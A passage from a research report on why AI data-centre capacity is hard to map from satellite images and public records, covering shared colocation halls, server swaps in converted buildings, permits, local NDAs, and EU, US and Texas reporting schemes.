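The difficulty comes from tenants sharing a building, and a leased site with only one tenant avoids it. QTS also built a campus at Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, where Microsoft is the tenant. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* uses satellite and drone images, the cooling model, company disclosures and information on chips to estimate 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100-equivalents. This was possible because the cooling equipment counted serves one customer. The usual factor of 1.4 still applies, but there is no need to guess how much of the heat comes from other tenants, such as a bank.

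Researchers still need other evidence to establish that a campus has only one tenant. In 2022 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the planned Fayetteville campus as multi-tenant, like the one on Jefferson Street, and readers couldn't have discovered the error from a picture of the finished buildings. A campus with one tenant can also have more than one user. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Microsoft probably both use the Fayetteville chips, but researchers can't determine each company's share from the cooling equipment.

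Renting an entire hall is an intermediate case. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each at Ajman. If one tenant leased three of them, it could use at most 15 MW, and images could help confirm that the halls exist. If a tenant rents only a few rows of racks in a shared hall, the analyst has no separate hall to measure and needs a chip count, the contracted power or the tenant's own statement.

### Whether AI racks outgrow shared halls

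All this would matter less if AI chips were moving out of shared halls, which could happen for several reasons. Many older halls can't power or cool a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which needs about ten times as much power as a typical cabinet. *How scale and occupancy shape data center and colo economics* (Rogers, 2026), an Uptime Institute analysis, finds that colocation is generally cheaper than building a new private data center, but gives advanced AI infrastructure as one reason to own a site anyway. Rogers also cites a global vacancy rate of 5% to 6%, and less than 3% in several large markets, so a tenant may struggle to find hundreds of free cabinets in one building.

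The objection is weaker for the H100 generation. One DGX H100 server draws about as much power as an ordinary cabinet, so a tenant short of power can put one server in each cabinet and pay for the extra floor space. Four servers in one cabinet draw about 41 kilowatts, and at that density xAI's 11,000 H100s would fit in about 344 cabinets. Switch, a colocation company with a campus in Atlanta, advertises up to 55 kilowatts per cabinet. That is enough for five DGX H100 servers, but only about half of what the 72-GPU cabinet needs.

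Landlords are also upgrading their buildings. Equinix's *Atlanta AT1* advertises cooling for "AI and high-density workloads" in a downtown carrier hotel, a building where many telecommunications companies connect their networks. Like Switch's, this sales page describes what the landlord offers rather than what tenants have installed. Epoch AI's notes give a hint of actual practice, citing an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of a "typical colocation data center" hosting H100s or the GB200s used in the 72-GPU cabinet. But colocation there could include whole buildings leased to one customer.

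The largest clusters of new chips most likely go into whole buildings, often leased from the same landlords, while H100s and smaller orders of newer chips remain in shared ones. The newest computing capacity would then be easier to estimate from satellite images, but the images couldn't show how much of a shared building each smaller cluster uses. How much these smaller clusters contribute to the gap in the maps depends on how many there are. At the central coverage estimate, the unmapped chips would need about 18 GW. It would take more than a thousand clusters the size of xAI's in Atlanta to use that much, so a hundred would account for about a tenth of the gap.

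## Satellite images of converted and refitted buildings

When AI chips go into an older building, how much an analyst can see from above depends on how much of the existing power and cooling equipment the owner could keep.

A factory or warehouse usually has far less power and cooling than AI chips need. Turning one into a data center means adding chillers or cooling towers, backup generators and often a substation, which an analyst can see by comparing images from before and after. An older data center already has such equipment. If its owner adds more, the additions are visible but look much the same whether they serve AI or ordinary cloud servers. If the owner only swaps the servers and stays within the existing power and cooling capacity, nothing outside needs to change.

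A factory conversion that reuses existing cooling equipment can leave less to see in satellite images than the conversion of an empty warehouse. QTS bought a disused semiconductor plant near Richmond, Virginia, in 2010, according to Baxtel's *QTS Richmond I DC1*. *QTS Data Center 1, Phase I*, by DPR, the builder that converted part of the plant, describes upgrading and reusing the plant's chilled-water system. The first 12 MW of a planned 36 MW came online in July 2015 after six months of work.

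### Server swaps

A building can't run more chips than it can power and cool, so even an invisible server swap has a limit:

number of AI chips = AI share × IT power / (server power per chip × 1.14)

The AI share is the fraction of the building's IT power that goes to AI servers and their supporting equipment, and it can range from 0 to 1. With H100 servers at 1.275 kilowatts per chip, a 36 MW building can run at most 36,000 / (1.275 × 1.14), or about 24,800 chips, while the same building full of web servers runs none. Images may give a good estimate of the 36 MW, but they don't narrow the range of 0 to 24,800 chips.

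The limit applies to power, so the building can hold more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Nvidia's B200s, the same building could hold about 43,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing H100s with B200s could raise its AI capacity by nearly three-quarters without adding chillers.

Meta has swapped servers on a large scale. According to Meta (2025), it built two clusters of 24,000 H100s in late 2023, each sized to use all the power in one data center building, typically in the low tens of megawatts. Its researchers soon wanted a much larger cluster, so Meta emptied five working data centers and filled them with 129,000 H100s within months.

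By the formula above, 24,000 H100s need about 35 MW. The larger cluster's 129,000 need about 188 MW, or 38 MW for each of the five buildings. That is close enough to 35 MW to suggest that the larger cluster also fitted roughly within the buildings' existing power supply, though Meta may have added some equipment outside.

Swaps of this size are probably uncommon because they are so disruptive. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Meta had to move thousands of racks. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta engineering executive, called taking down data centers in production "extremely expensive", and Meta had to do it without users noticing an outage. A company has little reason to do this unless it has chips on hand and no new building ready for them.

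The 129,000 chips equal about 8% of the AI computing that Epoch AI estimates Meta had in service at the end of 2025. Their 188 MW is about 1% of the roughly 18 GW missing from Epoch AI's map at the central coverage estimate. Server swaps alone could account for the gap only if there were about a hundred unmapped swaps of this size.

Thermal images would help only a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that infrared satellites could detect data centers in use, because constantly running chips and cooling may keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day. But a building that ran web servers before the swap was already warm.

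### The refit at QTS Richmond 1

QTS's campus near Richmond is a well-documented case of older buildings getting more cooling and power. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 1* estimates that five buildings there have 238 MW of IT power and 243,000 H100-equivalents. The owner of the chips is unknown. Two of the buildings, Buildings 1 and 2, predate the AI work.

By September 1, 2023, land clearing for an expansion had started and some materials were at a substation site. Epoch AI assumed that neither building was running AI yet, because they lacked the cooling for it. By November 2, Building 1 had chillers on its roof and around its perimeter, along with backup generators. By January 29, 2024, Building 2 also had chillers and backup generators, and the cooling towers near it were gone.

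Epoch AI judged Building 1 to be operating on that January date because it looked complete and its cooling towers were possibly giving off water vapor. It judged Building 2 to be operating on June 23, 2024, when it looked complete and most of the construction around it had cleared. In the June image, a colored smear on one of Building 1's cooling fans also suggested the fan was turning. Epoch AI estimates each building at about 47 MW and 34,000 H100-equivalents.

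| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1 and 2 ran no AI in September 2023 | Too little visible cooling | Assumed |
| Both later got chillers and generators | Equipment visible in images | Observed |
| They were operating by January and June 2024 | Finished appearance, possible vapor, cleared construction | Inferred |
| Buildings 3 to 5 started operating during 2025 | Finished appearance, full car parks | Inferred |
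| The load is AI | No direct evidence in the images | Assumed |
| The older buildings hold earlier chips than the newer ones | Which chips were available at the time | Assumed |

The assumption about September 2023 could be wrong if the site already had a small AI load. DPR had converted a building there into a working data center eight years earlier. If that building is Epoch AI's Building 1, which is uncertain, it already had at least 12 MW, enough for about 8,000 H100s. The absence of new chillers makes a 47 MW AI load unlikely at that date, but it doesn't make a load of a few megawatts unlikely.

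The start dates are also uncertain, because a building can look finished long before it runs. According to Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 2*, two buildings at a neighboring campus looked complete in January 2024, but their substation was still under construction. Epoch AI didn't count them until February 2025, when the substation looked complete and the car parks were fuller. Going by the buildings alone would have counted 72 MW as running a year too early. Cars are weak evidence too. The Federation of American Scientists study notes that they show only that staff are probably on site, and the cars may belong to people installing equipment.

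The 47 MW figure looks like an average. All five buildings at Richmond 1 work out to 47 or 48 MW, and all five at Richmond 2 to 36 MW, which suggests that Epoch AI divided each campus total evenly. An even split is reasonable for new buildings of one design, such as the three two-story buildings of 155,175 square feet each that Baxtel describes on the first campus, but two older buildings with a different history may well differ from the average.

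Chip type has a larger effect on the result. Epoch AI adds 34,000 H100-equivalents to its total for each older building and about 58,000 for each newer one, although their power is almost the same, probably because it assumes that the buildings opened in 2025 have newer chips. If the tenant has since put such chips into Buildings 1 and 2, the estimate for each is about 24,000 too low, and the chillers outside would look the same.

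The best evidence that the load is AI comes from QTS. The company describes a Richmond campus for a single tenant's AI workloads in a 2026 notice for a federal permitting program, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *FAST-41 Postings by Agencies for QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5*. It says 4 of 16 buildings are operating but doesn't identify the four. Epoch AI counted nine operating buildings at Richmond 1 and 2 together by February 2026, so either the notice covers only some of them or QTS counts differently. If Buildings 1 and 2 run ordinary cloud servers, the AI estimate for Richmond 1 is too high by 68,000 H100-equivalents, or 28% of its total.

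### Colossus 1 and other conversions

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis left far more evidence outside. The company built it in a vacant Electrolux factory, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of the conversion to April 24, 2024, when a new road had appeared on the site. It puts 35 MW of IT power in service by August 11 and 139 MW by September 2, with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

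The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had made the location public before either date. On July 9, 2024, it released a satellite image on which it had marked one substation and the site for another, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. The image was from April 2023, a year before the conversion began, so without the markings an analyst would have seen a factory.

New equipment soon surrounded the building. xAI brought in mobile gas generators to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, and it finished its first data center in four months, according to Cleanview. Photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site by April 2025.

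Researchers used later images to track how much of the cluster could run. By July 2025, Epoch AI's estimate was 340 MW and 276,000 H100-equivalents. An image from September showed that xAI had removed some chillers and was adding large cooling towers, while a third substation didn't yet seem to be connected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 268 MW and 209,000 H100-equivalents. In November, it returned to the higher estimate because the new substation was due to supply power that fall. An image from February 2026 showed the cables in place. The chips may have stayed in the building throughout, since losing cooling or power limits how many can run at once but not how many are installed.

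The estimates for Colossus 1 can also be checked against a company's figures. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of the site's computing capacity, which it gave as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's figure was 340 MW, and the GPU counts in earlier reports totaled 230,000. The figures match closely in good part because Elon Musk had posted a breakdown of the GPUs online.

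Other conversions came to light in different ways:

- **Colossus 2, Memphis.** The earliest entry in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes land clearing beside another existing building in February 2025. By September, 121 chillers stood there, enough for about 200 MW. A company filing later gave 210 MW for the first cluster, which Epoch AI takes to mean server power alone and converts to 239 MW of IT power. The chillers had given a figure about 16% lower, well within the usual margin.
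- **CoreWeave's site in Chester, Virginia.** Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* dates this conversion from a report about a $200 million loan. The money was for fitting out a former Capital One data center that CoreWeave leases. Epoch AI counted the full 27 MW from April 2024 because that was the schedule. The next image in its timeline, from January 2025, showed a finished building. A delay of several months in between would have left no trace in this record.
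- **Meta's Prometheus, Ohio.** Meta disclosed that the cluster would span several of its traditional data center buildings, weatherproof tents and nearby colocation facilities. New tents are easy to notice in an image. Older halls with new servers are not, and without Meta's statement an analyst could have credited the cluster with too few buildings.

The conversion in Chester needed little new equipment outside, but the loan report could reveal it by describing the purpose of the work. The satellite images of Colossus 2 were informative because xAI had to add nearly everything.

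A converted factory is not necessarily an AI site. According to Data Center Frontier's *Thinking Hyperscale*, QTS bought a chip plant in Dallas and a newspaper printing plant in Chicago to convert into data centers. It bought the Chicago plant in 2014, long before the current demand for AI chips. Companies also convert bitcoin mines.

### Amazon's buildings without visible cooling

Large new sites can also be hard to size from satellite images. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that a campus of these buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, about three times Colossus 1 on both measures.

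The New Carlisle campus is large enough to spot easily, but it has no chillers or cooling towers outside to count. Epoch AI's estimate there combines satellite images with regulatory filings, chip efficiency and other organizations' reporting. For another Amazon campus, Epoch AI lists an air permit and the backup generator model it names. These sources can work well, but they allow fewer independent checks than at Colossus 1, where cooling, substations and chip counts all gave similar estimates.

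A single older Amazon building would be harder to assess from satellite images. If Amazon replaced the cloud servers inside with Trainium chips, an analyst would see no change and no cooling units from which to calculate an upper limit on the building's power. The analyst might still be able to calculate one from the generators or the substation.

### Whether rising power density will make such cases rarer

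Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space. Meta's experience partly supports this. In Data Center Dynamics' *Meta details AI data center redesign that led to facilities being scrapped*, a Meta engineer says that when the company planned an earlier AI supercomputer, air cooling was "not meeting the mark for large-scale AI training". Meta used liquid cooling instead, unlike in its other data centers. The owners at Richmond and Memphis also had to add a lot of visible equipment.

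The amount of cooling equipment outside a building depends mainly on the total heat its servers give off, not on how tightly they are packed. Servers drawing 36 MW give off about 36 MW of heat whether they fill 3,600 cabinets at 10 kilowatts each or 257 cabinets at 140 kilowatts. Denser cabinets make it harder to carry heat away from the chips, but the building needs more rooftop chillers only if the owner fills the freed floor space with more servers. A building with a fixed electricity supply can't power those extra servers.

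Meta has since found a way to put dense systems into older halls. Its traditional data centers have no built-in liquid cooling, so it installs racks that use the room's air to cool the liquid. In the arrangement Meta describes, two racks hold 72 Blackwell GPUs drawing about 140 kilowatts, with four cooling racks beside them. That averages about 23 kilowatts per rack across all six, roughly twice the draw of an ordinary cabinet. According to Wccftech's *Meta's Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA's Blackwell GB200 NVL72*, the cooling racks allow Meta to use these systems in existing data centers. They take up extra floor space, but an owner who has just emptied a building may have plenty.

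Amazon instead uses chips that are simpler and less powerful than Nvidia's latest, and packs twice as many into each data center, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Gadi Hutt, a director at Amazon's chip design unit, told the newspaper that more exotic engineering would only slow the company down. New Carlisle has already passed a gigawatt without external cooling, and Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW there by early 2028. Checking the buildings added by then for outdoor chillers or cooling towers will directly test Epoch AI's expectation, especially if Amazon fills them with a denser generation of chips.

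The expectation is weaker for older buildings and most convincing for new campuses that use Nvidia's densest systems, where owners have every reason to build as much power and cooling as they can get. Server swaps will probably account for a shrinking share of the world's AI power as gigawatt campuses open, but 36 MW of hidden servers will provide more computing with each new generation of chips.

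## Permits, property records and official registers

Putting AI servers into an old building may change nothing visible in satellite images, but the work can still create public records. Most public records begin when someone needs a permit, buys land, asks for a tax discount or has a legal duty to report, and they normally name that party. In a shared data center, the landlord builds the facility, holds the land and runs the generators, so most of the records name the landlord and not the tenants.

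### Whom each record names

| Record | Why it exists | Party it names |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Generators and gas turbines pollute the air | The applicant, usually the landlord or a project company |
| Building permit | Construction has to meet safety codes | The applicant or property owner, often with the contractor |
| Deed or parcel record | Land has changed hands | The buyer and seller, or the current owner |
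| Tax or bond agreement | A company wants a lower tax bill | The company receiving the discount, which may own the equipment |

Researchers learn more from these records by combining them. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the sources for one public tracker, including Virginia air permits, county land-use files, parcel ownership records and a federal register of regulated facilities. For Ireland, the tracker uses planning registers and emissions licenses. All of these sources describe land, buildings or polluting equipment, not the chips in the racks.

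Permits can be very precise about size. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4.396 kilowatts of heat:

144,480 / 3 × 4.396 kW = about 212 MW

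The two figures differ by less than 1%. For a multi-tenant building, though, even a permit this precise would give only a total.

Tax agreements are the most promising of these records for identifying a chip owner, because a tax on business equipment falls on the company that owns it. One example is the Atlanta filing that revealed xAI's chip counts. Epoch AI lists the filing's fact sheet among its sources, and the sheet's title, "X Corp Generative AI Equipment Project", identifies both the company and the purpose. But the name on such a document can go out of date. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, not X, as the owner and user of the chips.

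Other tax agreements reveal less. Epoch AI also uses one for the Goodnight data center in Texas, where the company seeking the discount was Crusoe, the developer. Such an agreement identifies who is building the campus, which may not be the company that will run AI there.

At Harbor Halls, the invented building with four data halls, the deed and the air permit would both lead to the landlord, Harbor. If the GPU cloud company Northlight asked for a tax discount on its 5,000 chips, the agreement would name Northlight. The AI developer Quill, which rents the chips, has no reason to appear in any of these records because it owns nothing in the building and runs no generators.

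### Work inside an existing building

A developer who builds on an empty field has to buy the land, often get it rezoned, and then get permits for the buildings and generators. Each step gives researchers another chance to find the site. A company that moves into a finished building can skip most of these steps because the land stays with the same owner and the zoning already allows a data center.

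The air permit is the biggest loss for mappers when an existing data center is converted to AI, because its rules apply to the generators, whatever servers they back up. An owner who replaces web servers with AI servers without adding generators or turbines creates no new source of pollution to permit. A larger refit is easier to trace. QTS, for example, added backup generators to two older buildings near Richmond, which normally requires an air permit.

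New pipes and heavier wiring usually need a building, plumbing or electrical permit, even for indoor work. Some of these permits name the tenant, especially if it is fitting out its own suite. But inspectors need details of the circuits and pipes, not the chip model, so a bank installing dense servers might file much the same form as an AI company. Swapping servers in existing racks usually doesn't count as construction and so needs no permit.

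Permits for indoor work are also harder to find. An application for a dozen new buildings stands out in a county's files, but a colocation building with 200 customers may produce many small electrical permits over time. A researcher would need a reason to look closely at any one of them.

The useful records in two of the best-documented cases of AI chips going into existing buildings were X's request for a tax discount in Atlanta and the report of CoreWeave's loan in Chester, Virginia. If X had paid the full tax, it would not have filed an application. Both companies had a financial reason to describe their projects to someone else, so these cases are weak evidence of how many tenants moved in without creating such records.

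### Project companies and code names

Developers often set up a separate company for each site. This has ordinary uses, such as keeping one building's debts separate from the rest of the business's. It doesn't always hide anything. For example, the company name on one Virginia air permit, QTS Investment Properties Manassas, LLC, identifies both the landlord and the town.

Records are harder to find when the developer uses an obscure company name. Suppose Harbor had bought its land through a company called Blue Heron Holdings. The deed and the permit would be public, but a search for "Harbor" would miss them. The state's company register might list only the address of a law firm or an agent that represents thousands of companies. A researcher could look for the same address or signatory in filings for other sites, or wait for Harbor to announce the project. During negotiations, officials may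 also use a code name such as "Project Heron", which keeps even the project company's name off the agenda.

Neither method hides the site itself very well, since Cleanview still finds such projects by searching generator permits. The site usually appears on the map with a missing or wrong owner, which can also distort the estimate of its computing capacity.

In a shared building, finding out who is behind the project company identifies only the landlord. A researcher who traces Blue Heron to Harbor still doesn't know about Northlight or Quill.

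### Nondisclosure agreements with local governments

Companies also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which restrict what the officials may tell the public about a project. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby, both at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia, sent freedom-of-information requests across the state and found NDAs with data center developers in 25 of 31 localities, according to Development Docket (2026). The AI Now Institute describes the 31 as localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. The agreements prohibited sharing "business plans" and "non-public information", terms broad enough to cover most of what a researcher would want to know.

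Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that a Virginia study found NDAs for 25 of 31 projects, but most other accounts say the study counted local governments. In a count of governments, a county that signed an NDA for one of its 20 projects counts the same as a town that signed one for its only project. The study is good evidence that NDAs are normal in Virginia, but it doesn't give the share of projects, or of computing capacity, that they cover.

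Documents don't always take effect, either. In Lower Mount Bethel, Pennsylvania, supervisors' chairman David Ascani told the Sun-Gazette (2026) that documents involving the power company Talen concerned a possible land purchase and never took effect because Talen hadn't signed them.

Michigan Public reports that companies and officials who sign NDAs say they need them to protect corporate secrets and negotiate freely. Companies also have a commercial motive, since landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a tech giant wants to buy. Local governments may feel they have little choice but to sign. UNC School of Government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Economic Development* (2026) notes that companies increasingly ask for a signature before substantive talks can begin.

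Critics mostly object to how much the agreements cover. Researchers quoted in FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* accept that officials should protect genuinely proprietary information, but object that many NDAs cover any discussion, negotiation or proposal between the jurisdiction and the company. In Spotlight PA (2026), one critic argues that an official who signs becomes accountable to the company instead of the voters. The American Economic Liberties Project goes further in a 2025 campaign brief, saying that Google, Meta and Amazon use broad NDAs to prevent public input.

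Those objections about local democracy are serious, but NDAs probably explain little of the gap in maps of operating AI data centers. They mainly cover the period before approval, when there may be no building to map. Once construction starts, the land clearing is visible and the permits are often public. A tenant that moves into a finished hall may never need to negotiate with the county, and its contract with the landlord keeps its name secret.

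The use of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data centers is starting to change. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that it would stop using them with local governments where it builds data centers, which Bisnow calls a first among major tech firms. In August, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro banned NDAs on data center projects for the agencies he oversees. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the No Secrets for Data Centers Act, also targets them, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

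These measures should help researchers identify developers earlier. They apply only to secrecy between companies and public officials, so a private lease between Harbor and Northlight would stay confidential.

### Compulsory reporting

A government can also require companies to report on their data centers. The EU already does, and Texas has nearly finished a one-time audit. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, plans a national survey, and a bill in Congress would create a separate reporting requirement for AI sites.

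| | EU database | EIA survey | Texas audit | US House bill H.R. 9183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Proposed for 2027 | Due to finish December 10 | Pending |
| Size threshold | 500 kW of installed IT equipment | 1 MW of IT design capacity | 25 MW requested from the grid | Above 50 MW |
| Counts colocation sites? | Yes, as a separate type | Probably | Only if they request enough power | Yes, if they house AI |
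| Names tenants? | No | No such question announced | Asks about owners and controlling interests | No such requirement reported |
| Separates AI load? | No | No such question announced | No such question reported | No, but covers only sites with AI |
| What the public sees | National and EU totals | Totals only | Totals, plus sites that agree to disclosure | Reports, minus confidential business information |

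The EU and EIA thresholds are low enough to include many sites too small for current maps. At about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 500 kW can power roughly 340 H100s and 1 MW about 690. Either scheme could count a building like Harbor Halls without anyone having to find it first. It is less clear whether the answers would show that AI is running there.

### The EU database

The European Commission's 2024 regulation makes the data center's operator responsible for reporting, and in a colocation building the operator is the landlord. Operators had to file their first reports by September 15, 2024, and the next by May 15, 2025. Since then, reports have been due every May and cover the previous calendar year.

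The regulation requires operators to report each data center's name, municipality, type and opening month, along with the names and contact details of its owner and operator. The types are enterprise (one company's own data center), colocation, and co-hosting, where the operator also supplies the servers. Operators must also say if a site combines colocation and co-hosting. The regulation defines a "colocation customer", but the required information does not include customers' names.

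The performance indicators include installed IT power, floor area, total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment. Others cover water, waste heat, temperature settings and renewable energy. None of them separates AI servers from other servers. If Harbor Halls were in the EU, Harbor would report one colocation data center, with one energy total for all four halls.

A national official with access to the individual reports could still notice a refit. Suppose each of the building's four halls has 1,000 square meters of computer rooms and 2 MW of ordinary servers, for a total of 8 MW on 4,000 square meters, or 2,000 watts per square meter. If Northlight replaces the servers in one hall with 8 MW of AI equipment, the total rises to 14 MW and the density to 3,500 watts per square meter. Such a jump with no change in floor area would be a good reason to ask Harbor what had changed, although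 it wouldn't prove that the new equipment runs AI.

The signal could arrive late. When installed power changes during a year, the operator reports a weighted average. If Northlight made the swap on October 1, 2026, the report due in May 2027 would show about 9.5 MW:

8 MW × 0.75 + 14 MW × 0.25 = 9.5 MW

The full 14 MW wouldn't appear until May 2028.

The swap might not appear in this indicator, because an operator that can't determine the installed power may report the rated load instead, meaning the most IT load that the building's power and cooling can support. A landlord may well not know the rated power of every customer's servers. If Harbor reported its rated load of 25 MW, the figure would be the same before and after the swap. Measured energy use would still rise, so it is the more useful indicator for spotting a refit in a colocation building.

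The scheme also covers the capacity of IT equipment, though the trade association EUDCA says this applies only to equipment installed after June 6, 2024. This would still include most new AI servers, even in old buildings. But colocation operators depend on their customers for this information, and the regulation lets them collect it through an anonymous internal system. For the first two reporting periods, operators with incomplete data could estimate the share of floor area that their customers' answers covered.

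Outsiders can't use the database to do the density calculation for a particular building, because only national and EU totals are public. The Commission and the country concerned can see the individual reports but must keep them confidential. The underlying EU directive does tell member states to make owners and operators publish information about their data centers, except for trade and business secrets. An official register can still hold a fairly detailed record of a building that is missing from every public map.

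The European Commission published an analysis of the first year's reports in July 2025 and runs a public dashboard of the totals, according to its page on data centers. It planned to adopt a rating scheme in the second quarter of 2026. The EU's legal database now marks the 2024 regulation as amended, so some reporting details may have changed.

### The US energy survey

The United States has no comparable register. The journalist Clayton Aldern explains in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that utilities' sales surveys usually divide customers into broad groups such as residential, commercial and industrial. The surveys generally count a data center as one commercial or industrial customer among many.

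The 142 hyperscale sites that Guidi and colleagues mapped in Virginia use the equivalent of about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The difference suggests that a list of verified hyperscale sites leaves out a lot of data center load. It doesn't measure how much, because the first figure covers only the largest type of data center across the whole state, while the second covers all types but only one utility.

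EIA has been working on the problem for years. For a pilot described in its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results*, it sorted 115 buildings into colocation and private data centers because it suspected that the type would affect both energy use and the response rate. In 2024, it used emergency powers to start a survey of cryptocurrency mines. The survey stopped after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

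In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site. The pilot questions covered electricity use, the type of data center, its age and floor area, its cooling, and some server metrics. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said it would run a second round in at least three more states and then develop a mandatory national survey.

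On November 27, EIA proposed an annual data center energy survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours, or just under nine hours each. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the survey would start later that year. The notice doesn't list the questions and, despite EIA's earlier plan, doesn't state whether companies would have to answer.

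The new survey would probably cover colocation sites. EIA's letter defines a data center facility as a dedicated building, or a "delineated" portion of one, that primarily houses servers. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes a similar scope but adds campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. This scope would include computer rooms inside other buildings, which some analysts leave out. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* cites an estimate that hyperscale and colocation centers had 74% of all servers in 2023, leaving about a quarter elsewhere.

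The word "delineated" could also allow a single leased hall to count as a facility. If EIA asked Northlight to report on its hall, the agency would learn the name of a tenant. If it asked Harbor to report on the whole building, as the pilots' focus on companies operating data centers suggests it might, the AI chips would again be indistinguishable within the building's total. The final form and its instructions will determine who reports and on what space.

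EIA plans to publish the survey results only as totals. These would give researchers a much more reliable figure for US data center electricity use, but without a question about AI, they couldn't replace the estimate of installed AI chips used to calculate the maps' coverage.

According to 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would make the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of utilities. That could provide better totals, but in a shared building the utility's customer may be the landlord, and the utility may have no reason to know how much power each tenant uses.

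### Texas and the proposal for AI sites

Texas has asked more directly about ownership. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a data center audit in 2026 and paused grid approvals for large new data centers until it was complete. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to 247 projects requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting between 25 and 75 MW. One of the questionnaire's nine sections covers "ownership and controlling interests", according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

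Asking about controlling interests should at least let the state identify who is behind an obscurely named project company, but it is less likely to reveal a customer that only rents space. The audit covers projects seeking power from the grid, so replacing servers within a building's existing power supply wouldn't trigger it.

KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had responded by early December. ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked developers for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. Only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to this. ERCOT thought the exact locations might be part of the problem and offered to publish only the county. The responses show that companies will tell a regulator much more than they will tell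 the public, although some may have refused over a single item because ERCOT didn't let them choose which items to publish.

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, is the only one of these schemes written specifically for AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill would require a yearly report to the Environmental Protection Agency from any facility, or connected group of facilities, above 50 MW that houses equipment for training or running AI. The agency would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information.

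Harbor Halls would be too small to qualify. QTS's 72 MW building in Atlanta would exceed the threshold and houses AI chips, so its operator would probably have to report. That would confirm that the building houses AI, which can't be seen from its roof. But the duty covers the facility's environmental impact, and unless the agency asked for a breakdown, the report would combine xAI's servers with those of every other customer.

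## Leases and company filings that identify tenants

Permits and land records mostly identify the landlord, while the tenant's name is in the lease, which is usually private. But publicly traded companies have to tell investors about large commitments, and data center leases are now among the largest that AI companies make.

### How much capacity is leased

North America had 39 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, according to the property company JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026). Landlords rented out 19 GW of this, and hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, owned the other 20 GW. Another 35 GW was under construction, nearly 60% of it for lease. If developers finish all 35 GW, the leased share will rise from 49% to about 54%.

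These figures cover all data centers, not just those used for AI. The total also seems to leave out buildings that banks and other ordinary companies own for their own use, and including them would lower the leased share. The share also varies by region, and around Columbus, Ohio, landlords rented out only 26% of capacity.

JLL counts both single-tenant campuses and multi-tenant buildings as leased, so shared buildings must hold less than 49% of capacity. Leasing isn't new to the industry. Hyperscalers' own buildings rose from 20% of construction in the 2010s to 40% at the end of 2025, so landlords now build a smaller share of a much larger total.

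Batson puts vacancy in these buildings at 1%, and companies had committed to 92% of the capacity under construction, either by signing a lease or by building for themselves. Nearly every building therefore has a current or planned occupant, but often only the parties to the contract know who it is.

The survey's only AI figures are for announced projects. It links OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly 10 GW of projects announced in 2025, and GPU cloud companies to about 1 GW, but it doesn't separate leased projects from owned ones. Epoch AI's map can't show what share of AI computing is leased either, because its records have no field for the landlord.

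### CoreWeave's fleet in its annual report

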